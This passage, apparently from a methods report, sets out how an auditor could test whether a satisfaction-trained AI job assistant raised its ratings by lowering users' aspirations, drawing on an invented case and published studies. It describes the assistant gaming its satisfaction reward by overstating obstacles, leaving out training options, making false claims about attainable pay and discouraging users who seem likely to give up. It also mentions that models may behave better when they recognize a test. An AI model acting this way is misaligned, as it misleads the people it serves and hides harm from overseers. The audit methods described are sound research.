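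In the worse district, 292 people took part. Those given no performance information rated their satisfaction at 3.23 on average on a five-point scale. Those who read that the district recycled only 23% of its waste rated theirs 0.26 points lower, though the evidence for this difference is borderline. James and Moseley had predicted that such news would make people more likely to speak up. But only 7% of those who saw the recycling rate alone joined the consultation, and 8% of those who saw both the rate and the ranking, compared with 18% of those given no performance information. Among those who saw only the ranking, 19% joined.

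In the better district, with 332 participants, good news improved people's view of the council's performance but did not raise their satisfaction. Of those who got no information, 30% joined the consultation, compared with just over 40% of those who read the recycling rate, a difference that could be due to chance.

The groups in the worse district had only 73 people each, so 18% and 7% represent about 13 and 5 people. Responding to a consultation also isn't the same as complaining, since people can use it to praise the council. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that silence means contentment, or that people who can't leave will speak up. Residents could hardly escape their district's recycling service without moving house. James and Moseley suggest that people doubted their opinions would change anything, because the district had performed badly for some time. They think people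 might be more willing to speak up after a recent decline.

Unlike these residents, the job assistant's users are quieter but more satisfied. This fits lower standards better than a loss of hope alone. It would also fit a harmless explanation, that users have found good jobs and no longer care about a late payment.

### Estimating under-reporting from duplicate reports

Cities face a similar problem when residents report fallen trees and potholes. A neighborhood that sends few reports may have few problems, or residents who don't report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate the two without an independent count of the problems. They use the fact that several people often report the same one:

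1. Assume that once a tree has fallen, reports of it arrive independently at a constant average rate, λ per day. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ days.
2. Start a clock at the first report, since this is the earliest moment at which anyone can be sure that the tree is down.
3. Stop the clock when the city inspects the tree or starts work on it, or after a fixed limit, such as 100 days, if that comes first.
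4. Count the further reports that arrive while the clock is running, leaving out repeats by the same person.
5. Add up these duplicates over all trees of the same kind, and divide by the total time on the clocks. The result is an estimate of λ.

Suppose residents report 100 fallen trees in each of two neighborhoods, and the clocks in each run for a total of 1,000 days. Residents of the first neighborhood send 200 duplicate reports, so λ is 0.2 per day and the average wait for a first report is 5 days. Residents of the second send 50, so λ is 0.05 and the average wait is 20 days. If neighbors clear any unreported tree after 20 days, the model implies that 2% (e⁻⁴) of fallen trees in the first neighborhood and 37% (e⁻¹) in the second are never reported. The 100 reported trees would then represent about 102 fallen trees in the first neighborhood and 158 in the second.

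The rule for ending each observation period matters because periods that always ended just before the second report would contain no duplicates, whatever the true reporting rate. Liu and colleagues prove that the calculation works if the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports already received.

They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York, using a regression to adjust for the kind of problem, its risk and the condition of the tree. Queens had sent six times as many requests as Manhattan, but its residents were slower to report similar problems. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated delay before someone reported it was 4.3 days in Queens and 2.2 in Manhattan. Neighborhoods with higher incomes and more graduates tended to report faster.

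The researchers could check the predicted reporting delays against a tropical storm in August 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The model must also allow for incidents that could never receive a second report, such as a personal request to plant a tree, and it estimates that about two-thirds of the New York incidents are of this kind.

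Liu and colleagues warn that the method suits public problems and doesn't easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. It can't help with a course that nobody mentioned to Nadia, the laboratory technician, because nobody else will report it for her. But job seekers also meet shared problems, such as a broken upload page or a vacancy that advertises a false wage. If users were randomly assigned to groups, the auditor can compare how often each group reports the same fault. If both groups saw the false vacancy equally often, and users in the comparison arm sent 40 reports while the trained assistant's users sent 20, the difference must come from recognition, willingness or access.

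### Requests that get smaller

People don't complain that a service failed to provide something they never asked for, so a user who asks for less and less can stop appearing in the complaint figures. In January, Nadia might ask for laboratory work paying €2,400 within 40 minutes of home. In March she asks for "something steady", and in May for "anything you have". Each request is vaguer and easier to satisfy than the last.

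The share of requests fulfilled, the usual performance measure, can improve when users make fewer requests. Suppose a typical person in the comparison arm makes ten requests and gets five of them, while a user of the trained assistant makes four and gets three. The success rate is 75% for the trained assistant and 50% for the comparison arm, although the trained assistant's user gets less. The auditor should report the number of fulfilled requests per person as well as the rate, and have coders who don't know which group each person was in record what each request asks for and how precisely.

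Requests can also fall for good reasons. The assistant may have answered the user's question before she asked it, taught her to search for herself or helped her find a job. Comparing requests during the first few weeks, when most people in both groups are still looking for work, reduces the effect of users finding jobs. An independent interviewer can also ask, "If the service could do one thing for you this month, what would it be?" Users who name things they never mention to the assistant still want them.

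### Benefits that people don't claim

With benefits, the auditor can calculate from the rules who is entitled and count how many of them claim. But many people leave benefits unclaimed without any assistant discouraging them. *Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2025) reports that in France, 36% of people who qualify for the minimum income while out of work don't claim it, and as many as 68% of those who qualify for the in-work supplement don't claim that.

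People may not claim a benefit because they don't know about it, find the application too difficult, or feel ashamed. Castell and colleagues investigated these reasons in two nationwide experiments with French job seekers. In the first, they emailed people a link to an online simulator that worked out which benefits they could get. Of the recipients, 67% clicked on the link and 18% completed a simulation immediately, but the email had no significant effect on how many people received new benefits.

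The second experiment invited a random half of 60,000 job seekers to meet a social worker, who explained what they could claim and helped them start applying. About 21% of those invited had a meeting, and having one raised the chance of receiving a new benefit within six months by 29%. The meetings had no effect on health benefits, which required applying to a different agency. Castell and colleagues conclude that the effort of applying was the main obstacle, though they don't rule out a lack of information. The social workers may also have explained the rules better than the simulator did.

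Information about benefits has raised take-up more in some settings than in others. In an American study by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo of older people on low incomes who were not receiving food benefits, a letter about the benefits doubled the share who took them up, and help with the application tripled it. An auditor therefore can't assume that people don't want a benefit just because they heard about it and didn't claim it.

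### Telling people what they are entitled to

The auditor could run a similar experiment to find out why the trained assistant's users ask for less. After the six-month survey, the auditor takes the 1,500 people in each arm who weren't in the earlier test about funded courses and randomly divides them into three groups of 500. The first group gets nothing. The second gets a letter from the auditor that lists what the service owes them, such as payment by a certain date and any benefits or courses they qualify for, and explains how to complain. The third gets the same letter and an adviser who offers to fill in the forms. The auditor then counts complaints, requests and claims over the next six months.

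The letter will probably prompt more complaints in the comparison arm too, so the test is whether the gap between the arms closes. If complaints rise to 8 per 100 in both arms, the trained assistant's users had mainly lacked information. If they rise to 8 in the comparison arm but only 4 among the trained assistant's users, something besides a lack of information is holding those users back.

| When the users catch up with the comparison arm | Most likely reason for their earlier silence |
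|---|---|
| After the letter alone | They didn't know what the service owed them |
| Only with an adviser's help | The process was too hard |
| Not even with help | They doubt that it would work, or no longer mind |

Two questions can help with the bottom row. "If you complained, how likely is it that anything would change?" measures hope of redress, and "Is it acceptable for a payment to arrive two weeks late?" measures a standard. If users answer the first question the same way as the comparison arm but are more willing to accept the late payment, the auditor has evidence of lower standards. A list of rights from an official auditor may also persuade people that complaining is worthwhile, so the letter doesn't test knowledge alone.

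The people who most need help may not accept it. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting raised the chance of receiving income support by 7 percentage points among those who came because of the invitation, but would have raised it by 19 points among those who stayed away. The adviser should therefore call people rather than wait for them to make an appointment.

Complaints are also rare, which makes the test imprecise. Suppose complaints among the trained assistant's users doubled from 3 to 6 per 100, or from 15 to 30 in a group of 500. The audit would miss that change more than a third of the time. Benefit claims are more common, so the test can measure them more precisely. After the test, everyone should get the letter and the offer of help.

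### Why people stay

Suppose that, among people still looking for work after six months, 85% of the trained assistant's users are still using it, compared with 75% in the comparison arm. They may stay because it helps them, because they can no longer manage without it, or because they have nowhere else to go. The last reason is a serious possibility in a public employment service, where people may have to stay registered to keep their benefits.

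The auditor can offer a random group of users an easy switch to a human adviser, with a same-day appointment. If many accept, they had probably stayed because they had no alternative. If few do, they may be satisfied or dependent, or they may have come to believe that no adviser could find them anything better. To test for dependence, the auditor can ask volunteers from both arms to find three suitable vacancies and write an application without the assistant. Users who stayed because they were satisfied should do about as well as the comparison arm. If the trained assistant's users do worse, although both arms had similar skills at sign-up, using it has probably left them less able to search alone.

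Exit can also reduce complaints directly. If 120 people in a group of 2,000 would have complained but 40 of them leave first, complaints fall from 6 to 4 per 100 even if no problem has been solved. This is another reason to follow up everyone the auditor assigned, because a log of active users doesn't show whether people who left found work or gave up on the service.

### When actions should outweigh answers

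People's actions are better evidence than their statements when acting requires them to give something up, they know their options, and the assistant doesn't control the channel. A user gives up nothing by giving a rating of 8, and training has pushed the assistant to produce high ratings. If she then switches to a human adviser as soon as one is available, that choice should count for more than her rating.

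Auditors should give surveys more weight when people complain, make requests or leave through the assistant, when nobody knows how many people had reason to act, or when acting is difficult, as applying for benefits was for the French job seekers. They should be especially cautious about complaint figures if the service knows it will be judged by them, because it can improve the figures by discouraging complaints.

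Doing something is also usually more informative than not doing it. If Nadia tells an interviewer that laboratory work was dull but enrolls in the course the day after the letter arrives, the auditor can be fairly sure that she still wanted it. If she doesn't enroll, the auditor has to ask her why.

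## Checking the system's own messages for expectation-lowering

Nadia may not know why she turned the course down, because six months of advice is hard to remember and people tend to think they have always wanted what they want now. But the employment service has kept every message the assistant sent her. An auditor can read such messages from both groups to see whether satisfaction training made the assistant more discouraging, and what kind of discouragement it learned.

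Good advisers also say discouraging things, so the auditor needs a coding scheme that pairs each suspect kind of sentence with the honest kind it resembles. A coding scheme is a set of rules for what to mark and how to label it.

### Six kinds of message

| Type of message | Example | Accurate and helpful sentence it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people worse off | "Many people with foreign diplomas find no work at all, so you're doing well." | "Of the 50 people who took the course last year, 30 found laboratory work and 20 didn't." |
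| Treating a fixable problem as normal | "First payments are always late, so try not to worry." | "First payments are often late. Yours is nine days overdue, and this form will speed it up." |
| Overstating obstacles | "Getting a diploma recognized takes years, and hardly anyone manages it." | "Recognition takes an eight-month course, and you'd have no wage while you study." |
| Praising acceptance | "It shows real maturity that you've let go of the laboratory." | "You compared both jobs and chose the one near your son's school. That's a good reason." |
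| Urging an early settlement | "Take this offer. People who hold out usually regret it." | "This offer closes on Friday, and your benefits end in three weeks." |
| Leaving out better options | "With your background, care homes are the place to look." | "You said you can't study full time, so here are jobs you can start now." |

The sentences on the right can be as unwelcome as those on the left, but most of them give the user something to check or act on, such as a figure, a deadline or a form. That doesn't prove they are honest, because a language model can invent a figure.

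Coders should therefore label the type of message first and leave someone else to check the facts. If they judged both at once, they would rely on their own beliefs about the job market, and a coder who thinks foreign diplomas are worthless would let the third example pass. A marked sentence is only a possible case of suppression until the auditor has applied the four questions about accuracy, reach, gain and endorsement.

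Coders should also mark sentences that raise hopes. Suppose the trained assistant sends each user six discouraging and six encouraging sentences, while the ordinary version sends three of each. If coders counted only the discouraging sentences, they would find twice as many from the trained assistant, though it may just write longer replies.

### Sampling conversations and protecting privacy

The auditor should sample users rather than messages, because a few people who write every day could otherwise dominate the results. If 20% of users in the comparison arm and 30% of the trained assistant's users received at least one message that overstated an obstacle, the auditor would need about 290 people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

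A random sample will miss most of the targeted users if they are rare, though. If the assistant discourages only 40 of its 2,000 users, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. A language model can code all the conversations, and people can then read the random sample and the conversations the model marks most heavily. As with the interviews, auditors should use only the random sample to correct the model's overall count, because the other conversations were chosen for their heavy marks and don't represent the whole set.

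Job seekers tell the assistant about debts, illnesses and divorces, so the interviewer can ask them at sign-up whether coders may read their messages. The service can remove names, addresses and employers before coders see the messages. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the auditor should compare the two groups' sign-up answers and pay records.

Another method avoids human readers almost entirely. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a tool called Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A language model classified the conversations and described what happened in the relevant ones. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers read summaries of the groups instead of the conversations. This could cover people who refuse to let coders read their messages. But a group summary can't show whether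 a particular sentence to Nadia was true, and Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

### How well coders agree

At least two people should code each conversation in the random sample without knowing which group it comes from. The share of passages on which they agree can be misleading, because most passages contain nothing to mark. Suppose two coders read 1,000 passages and each marks 100 as overstating obstacles, but only 50 of these are the same. They agree on 90% of the passages, counting those 50 and the 850 that neither marked, but each coder marked only half of the passages that the other did.

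Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each marked a random tenth of the passages would agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If kappa is this low, the auditor should rewrite the definition and test it on new conversations before counting any passages.

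The auditor should report kappa separately for each type of message and each group. Coders may agree easily about late payments but not about praise, and an average over all six types would hide that difference. The auditor should check the model against the human coders in the same way, and the human coders against each other, because a model can't be expected to match people who disagree with each other.

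*Who's in Charge?* shows how much a classifier's apparent accuracy depends on the measure of agreement. The model that classified its conversations gave the same severity rating as a human in 74% of 350 test ratings and came within one level in 96%. But the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a coder who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The 350 ratings came from only 50 conversations, and one person did all the human labeling, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

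### Checking claims about what is attainable

Someone who knows the job market should then check each factual claim in the marked passages against records and classify it as true, true but incomplete, false, or impossible to check. The records should describe people whom the trained assistant hasn't influenced.

The last category matters because an assistant can discourage people without lying. Suppose it tells Nadia that most technicians with foreign diplomas end up in care work. Records of 300 such technicians show 180 in care homes and 30 in laboratories, so the claim is true. But all 30 laboratory workers were among the 50 people who took the course, so Nadia's chance of getting laboratory work if she takes it is closer to 60% than to the overall rate of 10%. It may be somewhat below 60%, since those who took the course may have been more capable or determined than the rest.

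Vague claims are harder to check. "Hardly anyone" could mean one person in a hundred or one in five. The auditor can ask job seekers in the comparison arm what percentage they think it means, and count the claim as false if the real figure is well above most of their answers.

### Finding what the assistant left out

To detect omissions, the auditor needs a list of the options each user had, because coders can only underline sentences that appear in a message. The reply that recommends care homes to Nadia, for example, looks like ordinary advice unless the reader knows about the course.

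Experienced advisers can write these lists before they see the assistant's replies. They should work from the vacancies and courses available on the day of each conversation, and from the information the assistant had about the user or should have asked for. If Nadia never mentioned her diploma and had no reason to, the assistant's failure to mention the course is a smaller fault than if she had asked about laboratory work. Two advisers should write lists for some of the same users, since they may disagree about which options are realistic. Coders then tick off each option the assistant mentioned before the user decided.

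The kind of option that goes missing can reveal more than the total. Suppose the lists for 200 users of each version contain 1,000 options, of which 600 are jobs that start soon and 400 are training courses.

| | Jobs left out | Courses left out | All options left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction-trained assistant | 120 of 600 (20%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 36% |
| Ordinary version | 150 of 600 (25%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 27% |

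The trained version mentions more of the jobs than the ordinary version does and far fewer of the courses. Shorter answers could explain why the totals differ by only nine points, but not why it mentions more jobs. The pattern fits a reward that arrives before long courses have had time to help.

Existing rating schemes may give omissions too little weight to detect expectation-lowering. The instructions for *Who's in Charge?* generally treat failing to challenge a false belief as less serious than confirming it. For Nadia, a false statement about the course might have been better than silence, because she could have checked it.

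### Changing one detail about the user

Users can't tell whether the assistant would have advised someone else differently. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, point out that an employer usually has the data to compare what it offers men and women, but a job candidate never sees the advice that an otherwise identical candidate received. In a paired test, the auditor sends the assistant two requests that differ in one detail, repeats them many times because the replies vary, and compares the results.

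In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested salary advice from four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini. In each request, a user applying for a specialist job in Denver asked what annual salary to propose first. The researchers used five fields and two levels of seniority, and varied a sentence about who the user was, such as "I am a female". They collected 30 replies to each version from each model.

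They report that in various cases the models advised women to ask for substantially less than men. They also found lower figures for people of color and Hispanic people, and mostly lower ones for refugees. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. This total is weak evidence about women in particular, because only 40 of the comparisons were between women and men. The rest compared ethnic groups with each other, or expatriates, migrants and refugees.

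The researchers then combined the descriptions with the highest average figures into one persona and those with the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the advised figure was significantly higher for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee". They chose this pair after seeing the earlier results, so it shows how far the differences can add up rather than how large they typically are.

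A general test of ability would have missed all this. When Sorokovikova and colleagues told models to answer exam questions as a man, a woman or a member of another group, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, fewer than expected by chance. An auditor therefore has to test the advice itself. The salary test, however, covered only one city and one language, and models could reply only with a dollar figure.

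Born and colleagues found the same direction of bias in newer models, using a different design. In 6,000 open-ended requests for help with a job negotiation, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher on average when the user was a man. In a second, preregistered experiment, they sent four models 80,000 requests that signaled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four recommended more for men, but the gap was about ten times as wide for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915) as for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594). Because the gap varied so much, they put more weight on its direction than on its average of $5,820.

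The models also suggested that women and men negotiate for different things. When they ranked 25 terms of employment, they put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men. The differences closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of which terms suit a caregiver and which a breadwinner. Each suggestion may be reasonable, and women may on average care more about flexibility, but these candidates had said nothing about children or what they wanted. An assistant that tailored its suggestions this way could change what people consider worth trying for without saying anything false.

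Results outside salary advice are more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only by name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking the model to rate applicants rather than rank them affected the results about as much as who the applicants were. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet recommended lower pay for her. In these tests, models judged applicants rather than advising them, so the results don't contradict the salary studies, but they show that testing one kind of question isn't enough to rule out bias in a system.

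*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues to the same group changed models' answers in different ways. Résumé tests often change only the name, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 14 models. For the job assistant, the auditor should try a name, a pronoun and a plain statement of the group, and report the results separately.

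The paired messages can also differ in something other than demographics. The chatbot therapist in the study by Williams and colleagues learned to recognize the few users who would reward harmful advice, so the auditor could write pairs that differ in how easily the user might give up. One technician writes that she has had ten rejections and is determined to keep trying. The other has also had ten rejections but says she is tired. A considerate adviser might speak more gently to the second but should still tell her about the course. If the assistant mentions the course in 28 of 30 replies to the determined technician but in only 9 of 30 to the tired one, it has learned to discourage users who seem likely to give up.

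Some details should change the advice. A technician with a foreign diploma needs a course that a locally trained one doesn't, so giving both the same reply would be a mistake. Before running each pair, the auditor should write down which differences in advice the facts justify.

### Comparing versions before and after training

An auditor can find a gap between two users without knowing its cause. Born and colleagues note that the gap they found could have come from the original training text, later training on human feedback or the instructions given to the model, and that finding the source would require methods such as comparing versions of the model from different stages. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) applies this approach to stories that models write about people in various occupations. It compares stories about people who differ only in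 gender, and examines a training dataset to see whether its gender statistics explain the behavior of the model trained on it.

For the job assistant, the auditor can put the same paired requests to the satisfaction-trained version and the ordinary one. Suppose they recommend these monthly salaries:

| | To men | To women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | €2,500 | €2,440 | €60 |
| Satisfaction-trained version | €2,480 | €2,330 | €150 |

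Satisfaction training accounts for €90 of the trained version's €150 gap. The service should still correct the other €60, but that part can't explain why the trained version's users are more satisfied than the comparison group.

The auditor can also take real conversations, stop each one just before a reply, and have both versions write that reply 30 times. This shows how the two versions respond to the same person at the same moment. It is weaker evidence of what would happen next, because a different reply would have led the user to write something different. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual, so the auditor needs to compare these replies with those that real users received.

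An auditor can sometimes test the reward directly. To avoid waiting six months for every rating, developers may train a second model to predict ratings from conversations. The auditor can have the ordinary version write 32 replies to the same message, keep the one with the highest predicted rating, and repeat this for several hundred messages. If the selected replies omit the course more often than the replies do overall, the reward favors leaving it out.

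Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test, using 360 invented prompts and a reward model trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the share that encouraged unhealthy reliance on the AI or distorted beliefs. A reward can therefore fail to prevent a problem without promoting it, and an auditor should expect to see some rewards that do this and others that promote the problem.

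### What *Who's in Charge?* measured

Sharma and colleagues' study is one of the few that look for loss of independence in ordinary conversations rather than staged ones. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

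The conversations took place in one week of December 2025. A small model first set aside those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000 of the 1.5 million. A larger model then rated each of these for three kinds of potential:

- **Reality distortion**, such as confirming a user's belief that the neighbors are spying on her.
- **Value judgment distortion**, such as ruling on whether she is a good person when she keeps asking.
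- **Action distortion**, such as writing a breakup message that she sends unchanged.

The most common severe case, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. These rates are probably slightly too low, because in a separate check the first model excluded about 12% of the conversations it should have kept.

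The finding most relevant to satisfaction training comes from a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of potential, conversations rated moderate or severe got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by saying they regretted it, but above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. People give low ratings to advice they know has hurt them, but a user who wrongly believes she can't work in a laboratory doesn't know she was misled, so she has no reason to give a low rating.

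Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this evidence. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different replies. Those who click a rating button may not be typical users, and the study covers only one company's chatbot. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow what people did afterwards.

The study has no category for aspiration suppression. Its instructions exclude bad advice on subjective matters, such as career choices, from reality distortion, so the advice that lost Nadia her course would probably receive a low score. Claude most often risked distorting reality by agreeing too readily with what users already believed. That often meant confirming their grand ideas about themselves, which is closer to raising expectations than lowering them. An auditor can borrow the study's methods but can't use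 its rates to estimate how often assistants suppress aspirations.

### Reading whole conversations

In January, the assistant tells Nadia that recognition can take a while. In February, it mentions that many people find care work rewarding. In March, it points out that she has been looking for ten weeks and that a care home nearby is hiring. A coder who saw these replies separately might accept all three, and would notice only by reading them together that the assistant discussed her future for three months without mentioning the course.

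Anderson and colleagues argue that tests of single sessions underestimate this kind of harm, because small nudges can add up. *Who's in Charge?* also instructs the model to judge the cumulative effect across a conversation. The employment service can go further by linking all of a user's conversations over six months, if she has agreed.

Reading everything also keeps coders from blaming the assistant unfairly. The assistant may overstate an obstacle one day and correct itself the next. Or Nadia may say that laboratories don't hire people like her, and the assistant may merely fail to disagree. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users often asked for the validation that could mislead them. Coders should therefore record who raised each discouraging idea first and whether anyone corrected it.

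For long conversations, a better summary combines the number of marked sentences per 100 replies with the coders' judgment of whether the user had an accurate picture of her options when she made her decision. If each reply has a 3% chance of containing a marked sentence, someone who receives 100 replies has a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), so counting users with any marked sentence would mostly identify the people who talk to the assistant a lot.

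### From messages to aspirations

Discouraging messages don't necessarily lower people's expectations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one side. Others read cards that favored one side. The researchers counted the model's manipulative cues and measured whether people changed their beliefs or took actions such as committing money. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how much the model influenced people.

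A message is therefore evidence of influence only if users' aspirations then change. If the trained assistant overstates obstacles more often but its users want as much as the comparison group does, the auditor can't attribute the higher satisfaction scores to suppressed aspirations. The service should still fix the messages, because misleading people is wrong even when it doesn't lower their aspirations. If aspirations fall although the messages look the same, the cause may be something the assistant leaves out or the vacancies it displays.

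The order of events can rule out some explanations. If Nadia had already stopped hoping for laboratory work at her two-month interview, a discouraging message in the fourth month didn't cause it. But a message sent before she stopped hoping didn't necessarily cause it either. Among the trained assistant's users, those who received the most discouragement may want the least, perhaps because the assistant says discouraging things to people who were already discouraged when they arrived. Random assignment rules out this explanation when comparing the two groups, but not when comparing users within one group.

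To test the messages, the auditor can recruit 600 new job seekers and randomly show half of them the assistant's real advice and the other half an accurate version that includes the missing options. An interviewer should ask everyone the same day what pay they would like to reach, then give everyone the accurate version so that nobody makes a decision based on advice the auditor already suspects. If answers vary as much as assumed earlier and the analysis adjusts for what people wanted beforehand, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about €80 a month. It would probably underestimate the effect of an assistant that repeats its advice every week.

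## Combining the evidence into a finding

The auditor of the job assistant now has results from surveys, payroll records, vignettes, complaint files and conversations. Nearly every result could have an innocent explanation on its own. People may want less because they have learned what local employers pay, and they may complain less because the service has improved. The auditor therefore has to look for the explanation that fits all the results.

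The table gives the pattern that each explanation would usually produce. Every entry describes the satisfaction-trained assistant's users relative to the comparison arm.

| Likeliest reading | Satisfaction | Objective conditions | Capability | Aspirations | Vignette ratings | Complaints per problem | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Up | Up | Up | Same or up | Same | Same | A head start that the comparison arm makes up by month 12 |
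| Suppression | Up | Same or down | Same or down | Down | Same or up | Down | Accurate correction |
| Accurate correction | Same or up | Same | Same or up | Down | Same | Same | Suppression through true but incomplete statements |
| Scale shift | Up | Same | Same | Same | Up, for jobs and everything else | Same | Lower standards that the aspiration questions missed |
| Rising aspirations | Same or down | Up | Up | Up | Same or down | Same or up | Harm in a part of life that nobody measured |

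Suppression and accurate correction are the hardest to tell apart, because both lower aspirations and leave pay unchanged. To distinguish them, the auditor needs facts about the job market and about what the assistant told people. More user surveys won't be enough. Sébille and colleagues similarly warn that a mismatch between measures isn't enough to prove a response shift.

The last row covers people like Graham and Pettinato's frustrated achievers, whose situation improves but who report that it got worse. A satisfaction reward would penalize an assistant that helped bring about such an improvement, and developers might replace that assistant with a worse one. The auditor should report this result as a success, even though the satisfaction score fell.

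Real results will often mix these patterns. For example, an assistant could help bookkeepers into better jobs while talking laboratory technicians out of theirs.

### The job assistant's results

All the figures in this case are invented. For simplicity, suppose that six months after sign-up, all 4,000 job seekers have found full-time work at close to €2,400 a month. The auditor has shown everyone the same list of vacancies and counted how many applied for jobs paying more than they earn now.

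| Measure | Satisfaction-trained assistant | Comparison arm | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 higher |
| Monthly pay | €2,400 | €2,400 | No difference |
| Monthly pay called sufficient | €2,200 | €2,500 | 10% to 14% lower |
| Vignette ratings | Equal | Equal | No difference |
| Applied for a better-paid job | 18% | 30% | 9 to 15 percentage points lower |

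Better pay can't explain the users' higher satisfaction. Their hours and contracts also match those in the comparison arm, though nobody recorded commutes. Both arms rated the vignettes equally, so a general shift in how users apply the rating scale is unlikely, but users may have lowered their standards only for themselves. They say less pay is enough, and they apply for jobs consistent with that answer. They also complain about 15% of their problems, compared with 30% in the comparison arm.

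This leaves suppression and accurate correction. The assistant has told many users that almost nobody with their background earns €2,500 in the area. The auditor checks this against payroll records of similar people who used the service before the assistant existed. Of those who kept applying for better-paid jobs, 20% reached €2,500 within a year. That is well above the 10% threshold for counting an option as within reach, so the assistant's claim was false and suppression is the most likely explanation.

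The share of users who applied for better-paid jobs was 12 percentage points lower, which is 240 fewer people out of 2,000. If a fifth of those 240 would have succeeded, 48 people will miss a raise of at least €100 a month. That loss would come after the six-month survey, so equal pay does not rule it out, though a service manager might argue that nobody has lost anything.

A trial in Uganda suggests that such losses can last. In *The Search for Good Jobs*, Bandiera, Bassi and colleagues (2023) offered some young job seekers six months of vocational training, and offered to pass the details of a randomly chosen subset to local firms. By the end of the training, the typical trainee expected a 30% chance of a job offer from a good firm in the next month. Only 16% of the trainees whose details went to firms got a call back. These trainees lowered their expectations, searched less and aimed at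 lower-quality firms. Up to five years later, their labor market gains from the training were less than half those of trainees who were not offered this referral, although both groups had learned the same skills.

The callbacks were real, but they depended on the firms' vacancies and gave almost no information about the individual trainee. A fact can therefore mislead people if they take it as a verdict on themselves. If the job assistant reports an employer's rejection, it should also explain how many good applicants that employer rejects.

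### How much of the gain came from lower standards

The service will also want to know how much of the half-point gain to discount. Suppose satisfaction rises by 3 points for each one-unit fall in the natural logarithm of the pay people call sufficient. Then the lower standard accounts for:

3 × ln(2,500 / 2,200) = 3 × 0.128 = 0.38 points

That is about three-quarters of the gain. The remaining 0.12 points must have come from something else, such as a friendlier tone.

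The result depends heavily on the assumed slope of 3. Stutzer's Swiss slope of 0.384 would give only 0.05 points, a tenth of the gain. The slope would have to be 3.9 for the lower standard to explain the whole gain. The slope may be steeper for satisfaction with work, but nobody has shown that it is eight times as steep.

The auditor could estimate the slope from the trial's data by comparing people in the same arm who call different amounts of pay sufficient. This is mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into an indirect part that works through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a direct part that doesn't. Here the treatment is the satisfaction training, the mediator is the pay people call sufficient, and the outcome is satisfaction.

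Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define the indirect effect for one person at a time. For a user of the trained assistant, it is her actual satisfaction minus what she would have reported with the same assistant if her idea of sufficient pay had stayed where the ordinary version would have left it. Nobody can observe the second amount. They prove that researchers can still calculate the average indirect effect under two conditions:

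1. Assignment to the assistant is unrelated to how people would respond. The lottery guarantees this.
2. Among people in the same arm who looked alike at sign-up, the pay they call sufficient is unrelated to how satisfied they would be at any given level of it. In effect, a second lottery has decided what each person calls sufficient.

The trial has no second lottery, and Imai and colleagues stress that researchers can't test the second condition directly even in a randomized experiment. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) makes the same point about JOBS II, where the mediator was people's confidence in their job search. The study didn't randomize confidence, so the analysis relied on the assumption that researchers had measured everything that affects both confidence and the outcome.

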